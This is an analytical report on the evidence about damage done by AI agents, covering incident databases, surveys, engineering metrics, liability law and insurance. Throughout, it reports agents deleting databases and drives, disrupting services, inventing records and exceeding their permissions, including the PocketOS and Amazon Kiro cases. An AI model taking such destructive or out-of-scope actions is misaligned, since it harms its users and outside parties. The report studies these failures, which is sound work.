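In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) looked for harm that agents had done to businesses. They work at Cyera, which sells software for controlling what agents can access. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on both databases, the security press and online forums. Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the records, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases, including 188 in which an agent did harm without an outside attacker.

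Halamish and Tokarev describe the 188 cases in one place as direct harm to an organisation and in another as cases that involved corporate production environments, so it isn't clear what the cases have in common. They also sort their cases into three categories: 59 of weak or bypassed access controls, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage. The total, 218, matches neither 188 nor 344.

The 137 cases of real-world damage come closest to operational failures as defined here:

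| Type of damage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Disrupted services | 30 |
| Silent corruption, such as invented records | 23 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

Even this group is too broad, because the disrupted services include robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers. It may also include some events more than once. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. The descriptions differ, but the identical amounts suggest that some of these incidents are the same event.

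Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, about 2.5 a month, followed by a sharp jump in December. If those 27 are among the 188 cases, at most 161 came in the next six months, or about 27 a month, which would be an elevenfold rise. If they are among the 344, the rise could be as much as 21-fold. Both figures are upper limits because some cases date from before 2025.

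Agents were also doing much more work by then. GitHub says agent-based development began growing rapidly in December 2025, the month of the jump. Agent pull requests roughly quadrupled between September 2025 and March 2026, if the third-hand September figure is right. At a constant failure rate, incidents should have risen about fourfold too. The rest of the jump could come from a higher failure rate, from work not counted in pull requests, or from a change in the share of incidents that became public.

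### How publicity distorts a trend

A public database counts only the incidents that people hear about, so its trend depends on the share that become public. Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents one year, and 1% reach the press. The next year they cause 1,500, but journalists have become more interested and report 4%. The database then shows a sixfold rise, from 10 cases to 60, although incidents grew by half.

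A drop in news coverage can also hide a rise in incidents. If agents cause 3,000 incidents in the third year but deleted databases are no longer news, perhaps only 2% get coverage. The incident database then shows 60 cases again, although the number of incidents has doubled.

Companies' failure to report some incidents lowers the count and may affect its trend. Halamish and Tokarev think that leaked secrets and agents that exceed their permissions are especially under-reported, because a firm can quietly reverse the change and may see no damage. Cyera benefits if customers believe in a large hidden problem, but the explanation is sensible. Amazon's Kiro outage happened in December 2025 but became widely known only in February, through anonymous sources. Delays like this make the most recent months look safer than they were.

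Issue trackers don't depend on journalists, but they get more reports as a tool gains users. A tool with ten times as many users could draw ten times as many reports without getting any worse. The 547 failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed came from such trackers, as did several of Cyera's examples. In one of Cyera's, a user left Claude Code unattended for about 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted much of the computer's main drive.

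Early reports can also exaggerate severity. A month after the PocketOS deletion, Cyera still reported that PocketOS had permanently lost recent data, although Railway had recovered it. Estimating incident costs from such reports requires checking how each incident ended.

### Surveys of firms

Anonymous surveys can capture incidents that firms never announce. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (April 2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that 65% of organisations had at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for managing the identities and permissions of software, including agents.

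Data exposure was the most common consequence, at 61%, followed by operational disruption at 43%. If these are percentages of the organisations that had an incident, about 28% of all the organisations had an operational disruption (0.65 × 0.43). That is less than half of the 65% that had any incident, and a more relevant measure of operational failures. The survey also found that 82% of organisations had discovered agents they didn't know they had. Organisations may miss failures by agents they don't know about, so the true share with an incident could be higher.

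A later survey gives a higher figure over a shorter period. In July and August 2026, 300 senior engineering leaders were surveyed for Undo, a company that sells debugging tools, and 81% said that in the previous six months their organisation had suffered an outage or other production incident linked to AI coding tools (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). The research firm Coleman Parkes carried out the survey, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

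The sampling error on 81% is only about four percentage points either way, but the sample is unusual because the leaders all worked at large US or UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases. Such companies probably have more outages than most, whatever tools they use. The wording is also loose, since an incident can be "linked" to a tool that wasn't a cause, and coding tools include autocomplete as well as agents.

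The rise from 65% to 81% does not establish a trend, because the surveys asked different people about different tools, and one covered a year while the other covered six months. Neither result includes a human baseline. If Undo had asked about outages linked to code that people wrote without AI, most of these companies would probably have said yes too.

### Why the share of firms rises with exposure

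Even a survey repeated every year with the same firms would be a poor guide to the failure rate, because a firm that makes more changes is more likely to have at least one incident, even at the same failure rate. Similarly, an agent is more likely to fail a task with more steps. The table uses the same formula to give the chance of at least one incident at two hypothetical failure rates.

| Changes in six months | Failure rate of 1 in 5,000 | Failure rate of 1 in 10,000 |
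|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 99.8% | 95% |

If every firm makes 5,000 changes and one in 5,000 fails, 63% of firms report at least one incident. If the firms make six times as many changes and halve their failure rate, the share rises to 95%. Journalists could then report that AI outages have spread to nearly every firm, even though each change is half as likely to fail.

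The same share of firms reporting an incident can also correspond to very different numbers of incidents. If all firms have the same risk, 81% corresponds to an average of about 1.7 incidents per firm in six months. But if 19% of firms hardly use the tools and have no incidents, while the rest have 20 each, the share is still 81% and the average is about 16. The share becomes even less useful as it approaches 100%, because a firm that goes from 6 incidents to 60 gives the same answer in both years. Asking firms how many incidents they had and how many changes they released would fix most of these problems.

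### The same teams with more AI

Engineering data can supply the missing denominator. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells software that analyses engineering teams' work, and the data come from the tools those teams use to write, review and release code. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two highest, which makes the report the best available evidence on how the same teams changed.

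| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

The incident figures are hard to reconcile. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests by 16.2%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36), but the reported rise is 243%. The same calculation for bugs gives a rise of 33% (1.54 ÷ 1.162 = 1.33), close to the reported 29%, so the large mismatch is limited to the incident ratio.

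A change in the number of developers, or different teams supplying different measures, could explain some of the gap. Averaging could also explain part of it, because a few teams that started with almost no incidents can make the average percentage change very large. Suppose one team goes from 1 incident per 100 pull requests to 5 (up 400%) and another goes from 10 to 9 (down 10%). The average change is a 195% increase, although incidents across the two teams rose only from 11 to 14, or 27%.

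The average pull request also became 51% larger, so a 36% rise in incidents per pull request would mean about 10% fewer incidents per line of changed code, while a 243% rise would mean more than twice as many. Faros plans to examine in a later edition whether size explains the increase. Until then, its data support a moderate rise in incidents much better than its additional claim that incidents have tripled.

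Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026) adds that the ratio doesn't connect each incident to a particular change. The ratio can rise without any pull request becoming riskier. Ardan Labs sells training and consulting to software teams, so it has little reason to play down the difficulties of AI-generated code.

Comparing a team with itself removes permanent differences between teams, but not changes over time. The quarters with the most AI use will usually be the latest ones, so the comparison also picks up anything else that changed over the two years, such as staff cuts, better incident reporting or outages at suppliers. GitHub had five incidents in August, and *GitHub's August Outages Show Growth Is Outpacing Infrastructure* (Smith, 2026) describes how an outage there can become a production incident for GitHub's customers. Faros could separate the effect of AI use from these other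 changes by comparing its teams with others whose AI use stayed level.

Faros also published only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use. That is a reasonable way to avoid reporting noise, but it leaves out the measures with no such relationship, which would have made the overall picture less alarming.

### How much of this is agents' own work

According to Faros, AI agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. GitHub put agents' share of first drafts at 17% in the same month, March 2026. The figures probably differ mainly because Faros counts a pull request only if an agent wrote and submitted it without a person starting the work. Under this report's definition, a developer who asks Claude Code to fix a bug and submits the result has also used an agent.

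Agent work therefore makes up much more than 1% of the Faros data. The share of AI-generated code that developers accepted rose from 20% in the previous edition to 60%, and Faros attributes this largely to tools such as Cursor and Claude Code working in agent mode, where the agent edits files directly. But the published figures combine this code with autocompleted code, so they can't show whether agents or simpler tools account for the extra incidents.

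Faros predicts that every measure would worsen far more if agents worked without people, but it has not shown this. The earlier session studies do isolate agents' work, but they measure complaints and errors rather than production incidents.

### Failed releases

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, studies how well teams deliver software. One of its standard measures is the change failure rate, the share of releases that cause a failure in production. Google sells AI coding tools and so has an interest in encouraging their use, but DORA's findings on stability are unfavourable to the tools.

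DORA surveyed about 5,000 people for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). The main result, as summarised in *AI doesn't fix your engineering org. It amplifies whatever's already there* (Sev, 2026), was that AI adoption was associated with both higher output and less stable delivery. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget that the report gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how far answers differ from the average. These figures show the direction of an effect but can't be converted into a number of incidents. DORA also changed how it measured outcomes from the year before, so the two years' results are not directly comparable.

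A DORA report on the return on investment from AI followed in May 2026. In its model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, according to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026). These rates are modeled, not measured in particular teams. The increase also matters less than the number of releases. A team with 100 releases a month would go from 5 failed releases to 6, but if AI also doubled its releases, it would have 12.

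The number of releases may not have grown much. In the roughly one-tenth of the Faros data that covers releases, weekly releases fell by about 11%, and 79% of the leaders in the Undo survey said that AI had not sped up their release cycles. With 11% fewer releases, the team in the example would have 5.3 failures a month instead of 5. GitHub's sixfold rise in agent pull requests may therefore overstate how much the exposure of production systems has grown, though a release can contain more changes than before.

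DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* suggests that an average failure rate can hide large changes at individual firms. DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reports that many organisations' change failure rates now swing up or down by 3 percentage points, against an industry benchmark of 4%. For a firm at the benchmark, that means 75% more or 75% fewer failures per release. DX concludes that AI amplified this volatility but did not create it. If the swings are about equal in both directions, the average could stay at 4% while some firms have many more failures.

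DORA's May report describes a dip in productivity during the first one to three months after teams adopt AI, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Comparing teams just before and just after adoption could therefore make a temporary dip look like a lasting trend.

### Failed builds and repair time

The most recent data point to an improvement in pre-release builds and tests, though not in production incidents. CircleCI runs automated builds and tests that check code before release, and measures how often they succeed on the main branch, the version of the code that a team intends to release. *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), CircleCI's report, puts the success rate in the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024, 70.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 76.7% in the second. The share of failed builds fell by a fifth in one quarter, from 29.2% to 23.3%.

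The improvement seems to have lasted. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter, reports that success rates had recovered from their five-year low by August, based on more than 22 million workflows that month. Activity on the main branch had grown by 17% since the first quarter. If the August success rate was at least as high as the second quarter's, the total number of failed builds still fell, to at most about 27 (1.17 × 23.3) for every 100 builds run in the first quarter, compared with 29 then.

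Repair times also rose and then fell. In February, a typical team took 72 minutes to fix a broken main branch, 13% longer than a year earlier, according to CircleCI (2026). By August, teams were fixing these failures faster.

However, a failed build often means that tests caught a fault before it reached customers, so it usually isn't an incident. A team that adds stricter tests can have more failed builds and fewer outages. The 72 minutes measure how long developers waited for a working build, not service downtime.

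CircleCI also compares all the work on its service in different months rather than tracking the same teams, so a change in its customers could change the success rate. Bowley, in *More code, less delivery*, questions the data on CircleCI's best teams because their average automated run lasts only six seconds, which is hardly enough time to build and test a large program. CircleCI sells build and test services, so it has an interest in showing that teams need more testing, though a recovery in success rates supports that case less than a crisis would.

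### Firms that report no rise in incidents

Some companies say they have greatly increased their output without more failures. In *AI Engineering Productivity Anything but Normal*, Tunguz reports that Replit doubled its engineering team and tripled output per engineer, a sixfold increase in total output, while incidents stayed flat. If the number of incidents stayed flat, incidents per unit of output fell by 83%, but if incidents per change stayed flat, the total rose sixfold. Replit sells a coding agent and Tunguz is a technology investor, so the claim is weak evidence without more detail.

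Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* reports that the company's engineers increased their output 2.5-fold without lowering their quality standards. Honeycomb sells tools for monitoring software in production, so its engineers are presumably better than most at noticing failures, and other firms may not get the same result.

Against these examples, Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that organisations with competing commercial interests have independently found that AI raises output and lowers quality. These sources are less independent than they look, which weakens the evidence from their agreement. 7ynk3r cites DORA's May report for a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents, but these figures match those from Faros, so they are probably the same data. Companies that sell analytics, testing and debugging also compete for customers,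 but they all benefit from the message that AI-generated code needs more checking.

### What the evidence says about number, rate and severity

| Evidence | Number of incidents | Failure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public records | Reported cases rose sharply from December 2025 | No count of successful work | A few individual losses |
| Surveys | Most firms had at least one | No count of incidents or tasks | Types of harm, seldom costs |
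| Engineering data | Up 58% a month in Faros' teams | Higher per pull request at Faros; builds recovering at CircleCI | Repair time for builds |

The evidence is strongest for a rise in the number of incidents, which appears in both the public records and the Faros data even though they have different weaknesses. Neither source reliably shows how much agent-caused incidents have increased, because the public records depend on publicity and the Faros data include all AI-assisted code.

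The failure rate is much less certain. Faros found more incidents per pull request, but its figures are consistent with anything from a moderate rise to more than a tripling, and they end in March 2026. CircleCI's data run to August and show fewer failures per build. Both could be right if teams had more failures over the winter and then adapted, or if better testing before release hasn't yet reduced failures in production.

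The data on severity is the weakest. Halamish and Tokarev mention a coding agent that spent $4,200 in three hours and a loop that made 2.3 million calls to an outside service in one weekend, but such cases became public because they were striking. No source here tracks the average cost of an agent-caused incident over time. If incidents rose by 58%, as they did in the Faros teams, the average cost would have to fall by 37% to keep the expected loss unchanged. The published data doesn't show whether firms achieved that with better backups and narrower permissions or whether their average cost rose.

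## Who pays for agent failures, and how much failure firms will accept

A firm can be right to keep using agents even if its incidents rise by more than half, as they did in Faros' teams. Preventing failures costs money, and so does leaving useful work undone. Whether the firm's choice is also good for everyone else depends on who pays for the failures.

### How many incidents a profitable firm accepts

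A firm that pays for all its own failures should give agents more tasks until the gain from one more task equals the sum of its running cost, safeguard cost and expected loss. The invented firm from the earlier examples expects to lose $4 per task (one $20,000 incident per 5,000 tasks). It also pays $2 per task to run its agents and $1 per task for safeguards such as backups and review. Any task that saves more than $7 of labour is therefore worth giving to an agent.

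The firm starts with the 10,000 monthly tasks that save the most labour, then moves on to less valuable ones.

| Tasks a month | Labour saved by each of the last 10,000 | Incidents a month | Expected loss | Net monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $14 | 2 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| 20,000 | $12 | 4 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 30,000 | $10 | 6 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| 40,000 | $8 | 8 | $160,000 | $160,000 |
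| 50,000 | $6 | 10 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| 60,000 | $4 | 12 | $240,000 | $120,000 |

The firm does best at 40,000 tasks, where its gain is more than twice what it is at 10,000, even though it has four times as many incidents. To have fewer than eight incidents a month, it would have to give up profitable work or buy more safeguards, which may cost more than the failures they prevent.

A safer agent can even increase the number of incidents. Suppose the firm has 100,000 tasks that save $6 each, rather than the 10,000 in the table. At a cost of $7 per task, it doesn't give them to the agent. If a better model halves the failure rate, the cost falls to $5 and the firm gives the agent all of them. The agent then runs 140,000 tasks, and the firm has 14 incidents a month instead of 8. With only 10,000 such tasks, incidents would fall to 5. Forecasters therefore can't treat the failure rate and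 the amount of work as independent, because a lower failure rate can lead firms to give agents more work.

Software companies already choose how much failure to accept. Google's engineers popularised the "error budget", the amount of downtime a team allows itself. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A team that uses up its budget is supposed to stop releasing new features until the service is reliable again.

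### When other people bear the loss

If customers bear half of each loss, the firm counts only $2 of the $4 expected loss per task. Its own cost per task falls to $5, so it expands to 50,000 tasks. The last 10,000 tasks earn the firm $10,000 a month and cost its customers $20,000.

The PocketOS deletion spread its costs in this way. Car rental firms shared the loss, although they had chosen neither the agent nor where to keep the token it used. PocketOS also suffered and could have lost clients, so it had some reason to be careful, but less than if it had paid for everyone's losses that weekend.

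A firm can bear a much smaller share of the cost when its agents overload a service that many firms use. If one firm's agents add $1,000 to the expected cost of outages, and 1,000 firms share that cost equally, the firm bears $1.

Competition can also push firms to deploy before they are ready. For example, two rival booking companies might each be able to save $50,000 in expected losses by spending three months on better backups before launching an agent. If only one waits, the other takes $80,000 of business from it. Each company therefore does better by launching immediately, whatever its rival does. But if both launch immediately, neither wins business from the other, and each is $50,000 worse off than if both had waited.

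### Care and activity level

Liability law can make a firm count the losses it imposes on others, but some rules affect only part of the firm's decision. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes care (the precautions people take in an activity) from activity level (how much of it they do). For agents, care means safeguards, and activity level means how many tasks a firm gives them. A firm pays for harm under a negligence rule only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

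Let x be the spending on care per task, p(x) the chance of an incident at that level of care, and h the harm from one incident. Apart from running costs, each task then costs everyone together

x + p(x)h

The level of care x* minimizes this sum. If courts require x*, a firm that spends that much owes no damages. It therefore counts only x* as the cost of another task and ignores the remaining expected harm, p(x*)h. Under strict liability, the firm counts both, so it has reason to choose the right amount of care and the right number of tasks.

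For the same invented firm, suppose outsiders bear every loss unless the law makes the firm compensate them. Suppose also that skipping the $1 safeguards doubles the failure rate, raising the expected loss from $4 to $8 per task. The firm has 60,000 possible tasks a month.

| Rule | Safeguards | Tasks a month | Incidents a month | Combined gain of firm and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 60,000 | 24 | −$60,000 |
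| Negligence | Yes | 60,000 | 12 | $120,000 |
| Strict liability | Yes | 40,000 | 8 | $160,000 |

A negligence rule halves the number of incidents because no firm would risk $8 in damages to save $1. But the firm still runs 20,000 tasks whose full cost exceeds the labour they save. A court can check whether the firm kept backups, but it would need to know what each task was worth to decide that the firm should have run 40,000 tasks instead of 60,000.

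*Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting* examines how the two rules affect prices and the number of firms in an industry. If firms don't pay for accidents that happen despite reasonable care, their prices leave out that cost, so customers buy too much.

Shavell's comparison depends on the assumptions that nobody minds risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. In practice, few people would sue over a $500 loss. And a start-up with $100,000 in the bank has little more reason to fear a $2 million judgment than a $100,000 one, so strict liability would not make it count the full cost of its worst failures.

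Courts would also be unlikely to apply strict liability to most agent failures without new legislation. They generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues against the second condition. The argument applies well to agents, because wider use makes them less likely to meet that condition while adding to the total harm. But even without it, deleting a booking database would probably fail the first condition, because it is expensive but not dangerous in the way that blasting rock is.

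### When vendor and user can both prevent a failure

In the simplest version of Shavell's model, only the injurer can prevent an accident. With agents, the vendor trains the AI model and sets the default permissions, while the user, who is often also the victim, decides what the agent can access, who checks its work and where the backups are.

If vendors paid for every failure, users would have less reason to keep good backups. The usual legal solution is to reduce or refuse compensation when the victim was careless. That gives users a reason to take care, but a careful user whose vendor pays for the remaining failures may still run too many tasks. Shavell shows that when both sides' care and activity affect the risk, no liability rule leads both sides to choose the best levels of care and activity.

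Prices can partly solve this. A strictly liable vendor could add the expected loss to its price for each task, and customers would drop the tasks that weren't worth the higher price. But a vendor seldom knows how good a customer's backups are. If it charged everyone the same, careful customers would subsidise careless ones, as in the simulated insurance portfolio that Xu and colleagues studied.

Liability matters less between a vendor and a customer who both understand the risk, because they can agree on a lower price in return for weaker guarantees. People outside the contract, such as the drivers at the rental counters, have no chance to negotiate over the risk of an agent's mistake. Strict liability therefore makes most sense for harm to outsiders, and least for damage that a firm's agent does to the firm's own data.

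The firm that deploys an agent is often the best one to hold liable to outsiders, because it chooses the agent's permissions and how many tasks it does. This reasoning applies less well to a fault in the model itself, which no customer can repair and which may affect thousands of firms.

### The legal position in late 2026

Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to about what the customer paid in the past year, and exclude liability for lost profits and data. Under such a contract, a customer who pays $2,000 a month and loses $2 million could recover at most $24,000, or 1.2% of the loss. The vendor therefore has little financial reason to prevent the largest failures, unless it fears losing customers.

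Several proposals would restrict these terms. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the AI LEAD Act, a proposed US law, would prohibit developers from unreasonably limiting their liability to deployers, the businesses that put AI products to use. It could also require deployers to pay in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model product liability bill that would void contracts shifting a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. Developers, distributors and deployers would share the cost according to their contribution to the harm. The institute's separate bill on catastrophic harm would make developers strictly liable and exempt deployers (Future of Life Institute, 2026). That approach would suit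 ordinary accidents poorly, because the deployer's permissions and backups often determine the damage.

Court rulings offer little guidance so far, and the best-known one concerns a chatbot rather than an agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case suggests that a business can't avoid liability to its customers by blaming its software, but the tribunal didn't decide what the business could recover from the vendor.

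*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few US precedents establish who owes compensation when agents do damage, or how careful developers must be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still prefers existing liability law to new rules. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, doubts that existing law is enough. He warns in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that an agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, yet leave no one liable. The main US hacking law, for instance, requires proof of intent.

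That debate and some of the bills are mostly about agents that break into other companies' systems. The bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). It would not cover an agent that deletes its own user's files.

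The proposals also divide along Shavell's distinction between negligence and strict liability. Stanciuc describes the Hawley–Murphy bill as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is close to a negligence rule. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would impose a duty of care on AI firms. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act is closer to strict liability, because it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. The act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

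The SAFE AI Act discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this an ambitious liability regime. The sponsors' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) puts more emphasis on safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties. The draft isn't law, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

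For operational failures, the clause's effect would depend largely on who counts as a third party. A firm whose own agent wipes its database probably would not count. PocketOS's clients, the car rental firms, might count, but a developer could argue that the agent acted against PocketOS and harmed them only indirectly. The clause would also give users less incentive than vendors to take care, unless courts could reduce awards when the user had been careless.

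While some proposals would increase liability, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for certain critical harms if they had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency documents. It is easier to verify that a developer has published documents than that its engineering is good, but a developer can easily publish them without reducing the risk.

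The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for a replacement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers software, but it compensates individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes, so it would do little for a business that lost its records.

### Insurance exclusions

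Insurance can pay for losses that a vendor's contract excludes, but insurers have been removing AI from some ordinary policies. Verisk, whose ISO subsidiary writes standard wording for US insurers, offers three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions of them:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
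- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for products and completed work.

Jergler also quotes a lawyer who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use these forms. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force by August. This doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover, since one record could apply to many policies or few.

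The three forms have a limited effect on coverage for deleted databases, because standard US general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property and so often excluded such losses already. A firm like PocketOS would more likely rely on cyber insurance for its own losses and on professional liability insurance for claims by its clients. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions have spread to professional policies too. Most insurers' wording does not mention AI, which *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes as a likely source of disputes.

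Exclusions can also cause disputes. Marsh, a large insurance broker, opposes broad ones. In Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Marsh's Nick Studer argues that AI will be impossible to separate from the other causes of many losses. Marsh earns money by arranging cover, so it has an interest in keeping policies broad, but the difficulty is real. In Amazon's Kiro outage, for example, if a policy had excluded losses arising from AI, the insurer could have blamed the agent's decision to delete the environment, and Amazon could have blamed the engineer's permissions.

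Some insurers sell dedicated policies instead. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy may not cover an ordinary mistake if the agent still performs as well as it did when the insurer tested it. Few firms have any dedicated cover, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells underwriting evidence to insurers (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*).

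### How insurers price the risk

With few past claims, insurers have to rely on tests and imagined scenarios, then charge extra for what they don't know. Suppose an insurer thinks a firm's agents are equally likely to have an expected loss of $4 or $8 per task. It has to charge at least $6 per task. Firms that know their expected loss is only $4 may refuse, which leaves the insurer with the riskier firms and forces it to charge more.

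How an insurer charges can also change how much a firm uses agents. If the invented firm pays a fixed premium of $160,000 a month for complete cover, an extra task costs it only $3, so it expands from 40,000 tasks to 60,000. Its incidents rise from 8 to 12, and the insurer loses $80,000 a month. Charging by usage, as Trout and colleagues recommend, avoids this problem, and a deductible reduces it.

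Simultaneous claims are harder for insurers to cover. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients that all depend on one model, and the model has a 1% chance each year of failing and costing every client $1 million. The insurer's expected claims are $10 million a year, but it would have to pay $1 billion in a year when the model failed.

The insurer needs access to $1 billion to pay every claim. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cover costs $50 million a year on top of the $10 million in expected claims. The insurer could instead limit its total payment for one event to $50 million, but each client would receive only $50,000 for a $1 million loss. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, told investors in October that the company wanted to better understand how AI risks add up across clients.

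### Whether firms already have enough reason to be careful

Some people would argue that firms need little help from the law, because customers may leave a firm that loses their data, large buyers can demand better contracts, and engineers learn from failures. The evidence partly supports this. Most enterprises in the Sinch survey had withdrawn a customer-facing agent, Amazon tightened its approval rules after its shopping site failed, and build success at CircleCI recovered after a poor winter.

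Doyle also said there had been very limited claim activity so far. This is only modest evidence that existing incentives are working. Regular, expensive harm to outsiders should lead to more claims, but claims can take years to appear, small losses fall below deductibles, and a firm whose policy excludes AI may not bother to claim.

Railway's response to the PocketOS deletion shows that concern for reputation can push a firm to fix a problem, but sometimes only after the problem becomes public. Railway began delaying deletions made through its API only after Crane's post had drawn wide attention, although another customer had already lost a volume the same way. Railway may already have been working on a change, but the public embarrassment gave it a much stronger reason to hurry.

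Reputation also depends on customers learning who was responsible, which is difficult when companies fix failures quietly or dispute the cause. Contracts protect large buyers better than small ones, who usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Firms learn much more from experience about frequent small failures than about rare, very large ones.
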